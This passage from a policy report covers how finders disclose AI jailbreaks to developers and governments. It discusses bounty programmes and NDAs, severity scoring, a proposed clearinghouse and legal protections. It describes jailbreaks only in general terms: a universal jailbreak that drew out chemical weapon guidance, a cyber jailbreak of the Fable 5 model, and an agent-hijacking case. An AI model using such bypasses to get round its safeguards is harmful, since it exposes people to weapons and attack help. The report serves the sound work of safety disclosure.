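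A company can also withdraw legal protections it has promised to researchers. In 2020 researchers at MIT found flaws in Voatz, a mobile voting app used in several US elections. Voatz denied the findings and removed its protections for independent researchers. HackerOne then dropped the company from its platform, but that could not restore the protections. Anyone who finds a flaw and relies on the developer's goodwill has to consider whether the developer would withdraw it after an embarrassing report.

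### Fear of lawsuits and fear of model bans

The studies support one part of the case that a model ban could silence finders, namely that people change their behaviour because of rare outcomes they have not experienced. About five survey respondents reported a lawsuit, while 49 said fear had affected their work, though some of them feared criminals more than lawyers. One ban could likewise influence many finders who had nothing to do with it, especially since they can't predict which reports officials will act on.

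But a lawsuit harms the finder. In the decision model for Pliny's case, it raises P, as a licence requirement does. A ban raises q instead, and deters only finders who would regret losing the model. Many interview participants accepted legal risk because they wanted users to be safe, and a finder with that motive has reason to worry about a ban. Even if we knew how many researchers withhold findings for fear of lawsuits, that number would therefore be a poor estimate of how many withhold jailbreaks for fear of bans.

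The usual precautions also help less with jailbreaks. Of the survey respondents who received legal threats, 73% consulted a lawyer, and one lawyer told Park and Thomas that appearing on a client's behalf is often enough to make a vendor back off. Some researchers publish anonymously or report through an intermediary. But a lawyer can't predict how officials will react to a jailbreak, and even an anonymous report can lead to a model being taken offline.

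The closest evidence in the interviews concerns political pressure. Participants said that legal threats were becoming more politically motivated, particularly against people who study social media platforms. One described a university that closed entire research programmes and laid off researchers under pressure from politicians. Fear of government can evidently stop research without any change in the law, although the researchers in this case stood to lose their own jobs.

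A finder might have both fears at once. A developer loses far more if its model goes offline after a report than it would from an ordinary flaw, so it has more reason to sue the finder or close their account. Nothing suggests that Anthropic considered doing either to Amazon, a major investor with many lawyers. An individual who had broken the usage policy to find the same jailbreak would be much easier to punish.

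A safe harbor for researchers would reduce only the risk to the finder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one for companies, in which a developer that finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive a reduced penalty or none. If governments treated jailbreaks this way, a finder could report one to the developer with less fear that officials would restrict the model. However, the proposal excludes certain serious cases, and officials might well count a universal jailbreak as one.

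## Reporting a jailbreak to the company that made the model

In the decision model for Pliny's case, a finder who fears a ban does best by telling the developer, as long as the developer has at least a two-in-three chance of fixing the flaw. The software industry's disclosure custom is meant to make such fixes likely. Much of it suits jailbreaks, but a jailbreak is harder to confirm than a software flaw, harder to fix completely and often riskier to publish. Most leading developers have no programme that accepts jailbreaks, and the two that pay for them require a non-disclosure agreement.

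### How the steps of disclosure apply to jailbreaks

Jailbreaks can be reported privately, as software flaws are, but one technique may work on several companies' models. Software has the same problem when many products share a component, and coordinators such as CERT/CC exist partly to deal with it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks the finder to send a separate report to each affected company. The companies then need a common embargo, because if one of them announces its fix early, attackers can try the technique on the others' models.

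Confirming a jailbreak requires more changes to the usual process for reporting software flaws. Most software flaws behave the same way every time, but a language model varies its answers, so a prompt that works once may fail on the next attempt. Suppose a jailbreak works 5% of the time. A developer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no successes and may honestly conclude that the report is wrong. The developer would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Finders therefore need to report the success rate and the number of attempts, and developers need to say what success rate they take seriously.

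OpenAI has set such a threshold for a related problem, text that hijacks an AI agent while it is working for someone else. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced in March accepts these attacks only if they work at least half the time. An attack that worked on one user in ten would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 100 agents if tried on 1,000 users.

The embargo can be shorter than for most software. Users of a hosted model install nothing, so everyone has the fix as soon as the developer changes a classifier on its own servers. Anthropic had a fix for the Amazon finding within 18 days of the export controls. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that treats universal jailbreaks much like software flaws and generally gives developers no more than 60 days before publication. Open-weight models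 are an exception, because nobody can repair copies people have already downloaded. Transluce may withhold dangerous details in such cases.

The biggest difference from reporting a software flaw is in the fix. A software patch usually removes the flaw, while fixing a jailbreak lowers its success rate. By Anthropic's figure, at most 1% of attempts with the Amazon technique get past its new classifier. At a 1% rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. That overstates the danger, since Anthropic expects whatever gets through to lack useful detail and also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. OpenAI also reports progress as a rate. Its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

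Old techniques also keep working from one model to the next, as 0DIN found when it tried known attacks on Fable 5. A broader fix may make the model refuse more harmless requests, as the Amazon fix did, so the developer has to decide how much to inconvenience legitimate users to address a given report. It makes sense to let the finder test the fix, since they probably know which variations are likely to get past it.

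A software advisory prompts users to install a patch, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install, and published details of a jailbreak may help attackers find a variation or try it on another company's model. Publication can still show customers and officials how often safeguards fail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that finders keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Finders would still get credit, though other researchers would have trouble checking their claims.

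### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

As of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all excluded jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability programmes they had. Google says it does this because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products.

Other organisations make a similar distinction. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Transluce counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if a specific, feasible fix exists, though it counts universal jailbreaks as vulnerabilities.

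Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Amazon case supports them, since Anthropic trained a classifier against one technique in under three weeks. It also supports Google a little, because the new classifier blocked harmless work more often, and nobody knows how to make a model resist jailbreaks in general. But long-term research on jailbreaks still requires examples, so Google's argument is a better explanation of why repairs may be slow or partial than of why a company would refuse reports.

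Google's in-product tools are a poor substitute for a reporting programme. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not track the report. They could also fill in a legal form explaining why the answer was unlawful in their country, but the form warned that Google might take no action. Neither tool had a place to describe the jailbreak method, which a developer would need to know to fix the flaw.

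### Programmes that accept jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Accepted applicants try to make the model answer a set of harmful questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000, based on an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are. Participants get free access to a version of the model with the current classifiers.

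OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five of its questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the company's bug bounty for other flaws can now pay more than three times as much for exceptional critical findings.

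Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, which it opened after the Fable 5 shutdown, is much less restrictive. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it, anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. But the programme pays nothing and covers only jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Someone who finds a chemical weapons jailbreak, or who won't sign an NDA, has fewer options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that such a person has nowhere safe to report the jailbreak, which is slightly too strong for Anthropic. The May 2026 terms of its main bug bounty exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them, and Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Anthropic also promises not to sue people who follow its disclosure policy, but the policy excludes testing of its models,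 so the promise may not cover someone who emails a jailbreak.

An email address for reports is also of little use if nobody at the company answers. xAI's bounty programme directed reports of "model issues" to a safety address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. His screenshots included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply.

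xAI may have read the report and fixed the flaw without telling him, and one case can't show how it treats reports in general. But its safeguards seem to have remained weak, since its Grok 4.5 was among the cheapest models to jailbreak in the July 2026 estimates by FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they know inside companies to get attention for their findings, which most finders can't do. Even FAR.AI finds that developers dispute how severe its reports are and decide alone when to act.

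Outside companies also pay independent finders for jailbreaks. 0DIN bases its rewards on severity, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for techniques that work on leading companies' models. However, someone with an urgent finding may not be able to wait for a contest.

*GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its programme into a public and a private one. A jailbreak programme open to everyone would probably attract the same flood, and each plausible report might need dozens of test runs and a specialist to judge the answers. This is a good reason to screen applicants, but a company can do so without forbidding them to talk about what they find.

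### What finders may tell governments and other developers

The table gives the latest dated terms for each route, with "unclear" where the published wording does not settle the question.

| Route | Pay | NDA | Telling a second developer | Telling a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic biology bounty, May 2026 | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with consent | Only with consent |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | $50,000 | Yes | Unclear, probably barred | Unclear, probably barred |
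| Anthropic cyber programme, August 2026 | None | No | Allowed | Unclear before publication |
| Anthropic main bug bounty, May 2026 (software flaws) | Varies | No | Allowed | Only after written confirmation |

Anthropic's biology bounty forbids participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent. The published terms make no exception for officials or for another developer whose model has the same weakness. OpenAI's summary of its terms for the GPT-5.5 round was just as broad, covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally ambiguous whether someone bound by either agreement may tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model.

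If one technique gets biological weapons information out of both Claude and ChatGPT, a finder who submits it to Anthropic's jailbreak bounty needs Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI. ChatGPT may stay vulnerable until that permission comes. In its main bug bounty, however, Anthropic promises that it "will never attempt to restrict" reports of similar flaws to other organisations. Its policy is also more open for flaws it finds in somebody else's software. It aims to publish the details of serious flaws after 30 days, and of less serious ones after 45 days, unless there is a compelling security reason to wait.

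There is a good case for more secrecy about biology jailbreaks. Participants see the harmful questions and may learn how the classifiers work, and either would help an attacker. A successful transcript may contain instructions for a weapon, which remain dangerous after the developer fixes the model. Variations of a jailbreak often still work after a fix, so even a patched jailbreak can give an attacker a starting point.

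These are reasons to keep prompts, answers and test questions from the public, perhaps indefinitely, but they are much weaker reasons to keep a finding from CAISI or a second developer, who could use it to reduce the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want NDAs to exempt reports to governments and to other affected companies. After June 2026, though, a developer has a commercial reason to resist the exemption for governments, since reporting directly to officials can lead to its product being taken offline.

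The developer can still tell governments and rivals about a jailbreak reported to it. Anthropic has promised the US government warnings, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information. But the company then decides how to describe the flaw, and the finder may be unable to check whether it passed the report on.

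An NDA also removes the finder's leverage. Schneier wrote in 2007 that responsible disclosure works "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". Few responsible people would publish a working biological weapons jailbreak, so that threat was never very credible here. They could instead announce that a jailbreak exists and that the company has left it unfixed for months, but the NDAs appear to forbid that too.

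Some finders may stay away because of the NDA. Katie Moussouris asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". A commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that the GPT-5.5 bounty matched their interests but that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". These are anecdotes, and neither company has published how many people its NDA deterred.

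### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Someone harmed with the help of a jailbroken model might sue the developer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is easier to prove if the developer knew about the danger and did nothing. A detailed, dated report is good evidence of that knowledge, so a company's lawyers may prefer not to receive one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of such lawsuits could deter developers from recording the risks of their models.

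Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash. The testimony shows that at least one developer worried about liability, but it doesn't show that any developer ignored a jailbreak report because of it, and OpenAI itself pays people to send such reports.

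Ignoring reports is also a risky legal strategy. The automated reply Barton-Cooper got from xAI would help prove that his report arrived, and a court might consider a company careless just for never reading its safety inbox. A busy or understaffed safety team would explain the silence equally well. Still, liability may affect how a company designs its programme. A private bounty under an NDA lets the company learn what it needs to fix while keeping the record from most potential plaintiffs, although a court could still order the company to produce it.

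### How severe a jailbreak is

A developer with many jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first. The software industry has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score flaws for two decades, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* examines what people who score jailbreaks can learn from that experience. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, but the danger of a jailbreak depends partly on what other models will do without being jailbroken.

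Anthropic's draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), takes this into account. It runs from CJS-0, or Informational, to CJS-4, or Critical, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores four criteria and adds up the points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A score of 4 means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. If the score is 0, the reviewer stops there and the finding is CJS-0.
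- Breadth is the number of targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total sets a minimum level. The reviewer may not lower it but may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has already produced a dangerous new flaw in widely used software.

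Readers can score the Amazon finding from the public accounts. In a hypothetical case for comparison, a researcher spends months on a technique that makes Fable 5 find unknown flaws in many kinds of software and write working attacks, usually on the first try. No other available model can do this, and the researcher tells only Anthropic.

| Criterion | Amazon finding | Invented universal jailbreak |
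|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models gave the same help | 4 |
| Breadth | Not needed, but above 0 because it found several flaws | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed, probably middling | High |
| Discoverability | Not needed, but high once an outside expert had described the method | 0 |
| Result | CJS-0 | Near the top of the scale |

The first result depends entirely on capability gain, which depends on whether the technique would have worked on harder targets, and that is still an open question. If it had, the first score would have been above 0 and the other three would have counted. A careful finder who demonstrates a jailbreak on old or planted flaws, as Amazon's researchers did, may therefore get a score of 0. This gives anyone who wants the developer to take a report seriously an awkward incentive to draw out something more dangerous.

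Anthropic's own scale also gives the lowest possible rating to the report that led to its model being taken offline, which is convenient for the company. Amazon is one of the partners working on the draft, which makes the result a little more credible, but Anthropic will still be scoring reports about its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want independent experts to hear appeals. Under their proposal, a company's leadership would have to sign off on any decision to overrule the experts, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

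The draft also leaves the developer's obligations vague. Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, but it gives no deadline for the lower levels. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so a chemical weapons jailbreak has no CJS level.

### FLARE-AI and the proposed clearinghouse

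A coordinator could spare finders from dealing with each company separately. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that feeds reports into CERT/CC's process, is a first attempt at this. Its makers come from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford. It is at an early stage, and developers can choose not to take part. CERT/CC usually puts pressure on an unresponsive vendor by publishing the flaw, but it could hardly publish a working biological weapons jailbreak. It could still announce that the company had not replied.

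Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more ambitious body, a third-party clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would work roughly as follows.

1. The clearinghouse accepts reports all year from people whose identity it has checked, under an NDA limited to prompts and harmful answers.
2. Its staff score each report on a common scale, with outside specialists to judge whether the answers are really dangerous.
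3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets an embargo long enough for a fix.
4. After the embargo, it helps the finder publish, pays a bounty from a fund that developers contribute to, and releases statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

A finder with a jailbreak for four companies' models would then send one report instead of four, and no developer would score its own flaws or keep a finding secret forever. Finders would also have some leverage, because a company that left jailbreaks unfixed would look worse than its competitors in the statistics, even if nobody published a dangerous prompt.

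For someone with Pliny's fears, the third step is a drawback because reporting to the clearinghouse would mean reporting to the government before the developer had a fix to show. In the decision model, this raises q, the chance that a report leads to an excessive restriction. A short delay before notifying officials would help, except where attackers were already using the jailbreak. The identity checks would also put off people who work under a pseudonym. A central collection of working jailbreaks would be very valuable to a thief, so the clearinghouse would need better security than most non-profits can afford.

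Developers would have to agree to join, and so far they have little reason to give up control over scoring and publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each company to say it will adopt a shared severity scale if its competitors do. In the meantime, they want companies to publish their scoring rubrics and keep programmes for reporting biological and cyber jailbreaks open all year. The two biology bounties already run continuously, so the gaps are mainly in other subjects and at other companies.

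### Whether government pressure opened the cyber programme

Anthropic has a restrictive programme for biology and an open one for cyberattacks, although a biological weapon could do at least as much harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The timing fits their explanation, since Anthropic announced the cyber programme on June 30, in the same post that reported the end of the export controls. The programme covered only the model and the kind of misuse that officials had complained about.

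The shutdown probably explains why Anthropic created a dedicated programme when it did, but perhaps not why the terms were so generous. Security researchers have expected coordinated disclosure for decades and would probably have criticised an NDA loudly, while biologists have no comparable custom. A cyber report is also usually less dangerous once software owners have patched the flaws it mentions. And some of the openness predated the shutdown, since the disclosure policy of February 2025 already invited people to email jailbreaks and allowed them to report similar flaws to other companies.

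Pressure on one company has not visibly changed the others. OpenAI doubled its biology reward nine days after the controls ended but kept the NDA. A month later, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks.

The pressure also caused major disruption. One unpaid programme for one model is a small gain from a worldwide shutdown, especially if other finders reacted to it as Pliny did. Officials could have asked for such a programme without restricting anything, and a legal duty to accept and answer jailbreak reports would have covered the companies that still have no programme. That duty would also weaken developers' incentive to ignore reports to avoid liability, because failing to answer would break the law.

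## Reporting a jailbreak to a government

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to a government if the developer doesn't answer or if they think officials should know. Several US bodies might take such a report, but none was designed for jailbreaks, and none has a clear rule against using a report to restrict a model. Aviation and cybersecurity both have reporting systems that limit what the government may do with the information. The aviation rules mainly protect the person who reports, while the cybersecurity law is closer to what someone worried about a model ban would want.

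### The executive order and Gold Eagle

Ten days before the Fable 5 directive, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July, when it was already taking reports.

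AI models now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Gold Eagle collects reports of these flaws, checks that they are real, removes duplicates and helps to distribute patches. A jailbreak is a different kind of flaw because it is in an AI model's own safeguards, and the order refers only to "software vulnerabilities". In June, Axios expected the clearinghouse to triage jailbreak reports as well, but officials didn't mention them in later descriptions. A finder could argue that a safety classifier is software and that a jailbreak is a vulnerability in it, but it is unclear whether Gold Eagle's staff would agree.

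Accounts also differ on how to submit a report. When Gold Eagle launched, Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone could submit a flaw through VINCE, the web platform on which CERT/CC coordinates disclosures. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that gathers AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. CISA's own account in August, as reported in Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), supports the law firm's version. VINCE seems the right choice either way for someone with a single jailbreak. CISA tells people to keep using it for traditional disclosure, in guidance quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

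A senior official said a team of government and industry engineers sorts the reports and works on fixes (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The administration had not named the participating companies at launch, so a finder could not tell whether a competitor of the affected developer would read the report. By late July, K&L Gates had found no published guidance on confidentiality, and it advised companies to consider whether regulators might use their submissions.

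Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could do real good if officials ran it well, but that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a programme this large. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Such a delay would be especially harmful for a jailbreak, because a developer can often change a classifier sooner. She also said that researchers had built up trust in CERT/CC and CISA over decades and had no such relationship with the Treasury.

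Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. By its count, software makers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

### A jailbreak report through CERT/CC

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled jailbreaks before. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle with reporting the techniques. CERT/CC notified the first developers on March 6, 2025, and published on April 25, 50 days later. Of the seven companies in its contact record, only DeepSeek sent a statement, which described the finding as a traditional jailbreak and promised continued improvements. But CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services to block the techniques, so some may have fixed the problem without replying.

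CERT/CC, a federally funded body whose notes CISA sponsors, received reports of jailbreaks that affected most of the leading chatbots, and no government restriction appears to have followed. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who finds a jailbreak and fears that reporting it will lead to a ban. But CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks alone as low in severity, and the case predates the government's use of export controls against a model.

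FLARE-AI, the reporting tool released in July 2026, gives finders some control over who receives their report. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, anyone can fill in the form and choose whether to send it to CERT/CC, government agencies, incident databases, developers or the sites that host models. When a finder chooses CERT/CC, its experts and a team that specialises in AI incidents review the report and contact the affected companies if they think the report warrants it.

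The report may still reach the government even if government agencies are left off the list. CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored research centre at Carnegie Mellon. K&L Gates points out that such centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, which may conflict with the confidentiality a submitter expects. Nothing suggests that CERT/CC has passed a jailbreak to the Pentagon this way. VINCE accepts some reports anonymously, but this protects the finder's identity, not the report's contents.

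### CAISI and the NSA

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, so it mostly finds flaws itself instead of receiving reports from the public. OpenAI described one such case in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. They could take over a user's session about half the time by combining these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The flaws were not jailbreaks in the sense used here, but the case shows that a government body can find a serious problem and the developer can fix it without a shutdown.

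CAISI itself can't restrict a model. But it is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary sent Anthropic the June directive, so anyone who reports a jailbreak to CAISI is reporting it to the department that imposes export controls.

The NSA has a larger formal role. Under the executive order, its director uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order's voluntary vetting period of up to 30 days applies to these models. None of this gives outside finders a way to report a jailbreak. In July the agency joined CISA and others in publishing guidance on disclosure programmes (NSA (2026)), but it is for organisations that want to receive reports about flaws. A finder might also doubt the NSA's neutrality, since the agency had reportedly wanted export controls before Fable 5 came out.

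The order gives limited protection against bans. Its section on advanced models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing them, but a later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and another prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The Commerce Department relied on export law, so it could demand approval for Fable 5 ten days later without breaching the order.

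| Route | Who may submit | Jailbreaks in scope | Who sees the report | Bar on using it to restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Anyone, by early accounts | Unclear | Government and industry engineers | None published; the 2015 Act might apply |
| VINCE (CERT/CC) | Anyone, sometimes anonymously | Accepted in 2025 | CERT/CC, affected companies, possibly its government sponsors | None published; the 2015 Act might apply |
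| CAISI | No public procedure for jailbreaks | Yes, in its own tests | CAISI, the developer and possibly other officials | None published |
| NSA | No public procedure for jailbreaks | It checked Amazon's | NSA and other officials | None published |

### What Anthropic passes on

A jailbreak reported only to Anthropic may still reach the government. As part of the settlement that ended the export controls, the company promised to quickly investigate any significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse that someone identifies, assess its severity and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It will also give officials the new safeguards to test and take part in the clearinghouse. Anthropic did not define "significant" or name the counterparts, and the promise has no exception for a finder who objects.

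The calculation for Pliny's case assumed that a developer forwards half of the reports it receives to the government. A finder should now assume that Anthropic will forward any report of a significant jailbreak. If officials react to a forwarded report as they would to a direct one, telling Anthropic has the same expected value as telling the government (−2.4 in the example), and staying silent is better than either.

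However, officials may react less strongly to a forwarded report, because Anthropic promises to investigate before it notifies them. In the example, reporting would be worthwhile again if the chance of a ban fell by about a fifth, from 5.7% to below 4.5%. That seems achievable, because in June the officials and the company were still arguing about what the report contained when the directive arrived. But officials may discount a company's assessment of its own flaws.

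The promise, like the fear of bans in general, is most likely to deter people with moderately important findings, since Anthropic presumably won't forward trivial bypasses.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI also tests models before and after release. It found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and the narrower one for Fable 5, and in 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI says it used the reports to improve its classifiers and other defences.

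The institute publishes some of what it learns. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) stated that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the expert time needed had risen from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. These findings show how fast safeguards are improving without revealing how to defeat them. Developers publish other results in their own reports, such as the Fable 5 launch document, and choose what to include.

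UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and isn't a regulator. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model, order a fix or take a product off the market. This probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, since the institute can't punish them for what it finds. It doesn't fully explain their cooperation, because the same developers work with CAISI, which belongs to a department that can restrict their products. After that department did so, Anthropic offered it more access.

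Developers have other reasons to cooperate. They get free skilled testing, and a government's involvement makes their safety claims more credible. They may also hope to avoid compulsory testing, since Britain's Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models. A better test would be to give UK AISI enforcement powers and see whether companies shared less with it.

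Because the institute lacks powers, it could not insist on properly testing the final version of GPT-5.5. Its status also does not stop another government from acting on a finding once that government learns of it.

### How aviation protects pilots who report

Pilots face a similar problem, because a report about a dangerous mistake may be evidence that the pilot broke a rule. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Washington and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

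The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip.
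2. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it and may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. They send the strip back with a date stamp as proof of the report, and keep no record of the name.
4. They put the anonymous account in a public database. If it describes an urgent hazard, they also alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it.

Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations forbids the FAA to use reports sent to NASA under the aviation safety reporting programme, or information derived from them, in enforcement. The programme excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes on reports about them with the names attached.

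A second protection applies if the FAA learns about the violation another way. The agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show the pilot is unqualified.

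NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The rules remain in force. The number of reports shows that people trust the system, but we can't tell from it how many accidents the reports prevented, because people choose what to report and the same hazard may go unreported elsewhere.

A similar system for jailbreaks would help finders who had broken a developer's usage policy, but it would not make a model ban less likely. Aviation law protects the pilot, but if an ASRS report revealed a dangerous design flaw, the FAA could still investigate it and ground every plane of that type. Amazon's researchers were never at much risk of punishment in June, so ASRS-style protection would have changed little.

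The part of the Aviation Safety Reporting System most worth copying is that reports go to a body without enforcement powers. A similar body for jailbreaks could check a report and compare other models before telling officials. It would still have to decide which findings were urgent enough to pass on immediately.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2015 Act comes closer to protecting a product from its regulator. Congress passed it because companies that spotted hackers' methods were reluctant to warn the government or each other, fearing lawsuits and enforcement. It covers information about cyber threat indicators, which describe threats and flaws, and defensive measures, which are ways of countering them.

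The Act protects anyone who shares such information for a cybersecurity purpose and follows its rules. Nobody can sue them for sharing it, and sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege. Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law, and the public can't obtain it from the government through a freedom of information request. Most importantly for a finder who fears a model ban, federal and state governments may not use the information to regulate lawful activities, including through enforcement actions.

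The exceptions are substantial. Officials may use shared information to develop rules on the security of computer systems. They may also use it to prosecute certain crimes and to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. A government lawyer would probably argue that a dangerous jailbreak falls under the threat exception. The protections also aren't automatic. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government.

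It's doubtful that a jailbreak counts as a cyber threat indicator. The definition includes methods of defeating a security control, but it describes such controls as protecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. A classifier that stops Fable 5 from writing attack code mostly protects other people's computers, and one that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't protect a computer. A court might read the definition broadly enough to cover a cyber jailbreak, but it would have more trouble doing so for a biological one.

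If the Act did cover Amazon's finding, Anthropic could have argued that the government had no right to base a restriction on the report, because releasing Fable 5 was lawful. But Andy Jassy described the finding to the Treasury Secretary in a conversation, which may not count as sharing that the Act protects. Officials could also have said they relied on the NSA's tests, and a rule against using a report is hard to enforce once officials can confirm its contents for themselves.

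The Act's results are mixed. Industry groups and the administration regard it as essential, and a senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. But the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system had fallen 93% between 2020 and 2022. The Act's legal protections did not change in that time, so they are not enough on their own to keep people sharing.

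As of early December 2026 the Act is in force, but only until December 11. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions with gaps between them. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A company deciding whether to share a finding therefore can't count on having the same protection a month later.

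### The CNAS proposal

Two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown, CNAS proposed a way to make the government's reaction more predictable. CAISI and the NSA would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also run a standing process for jailbreak reports, in which staff would reproduce each jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models, and score it on four axes.

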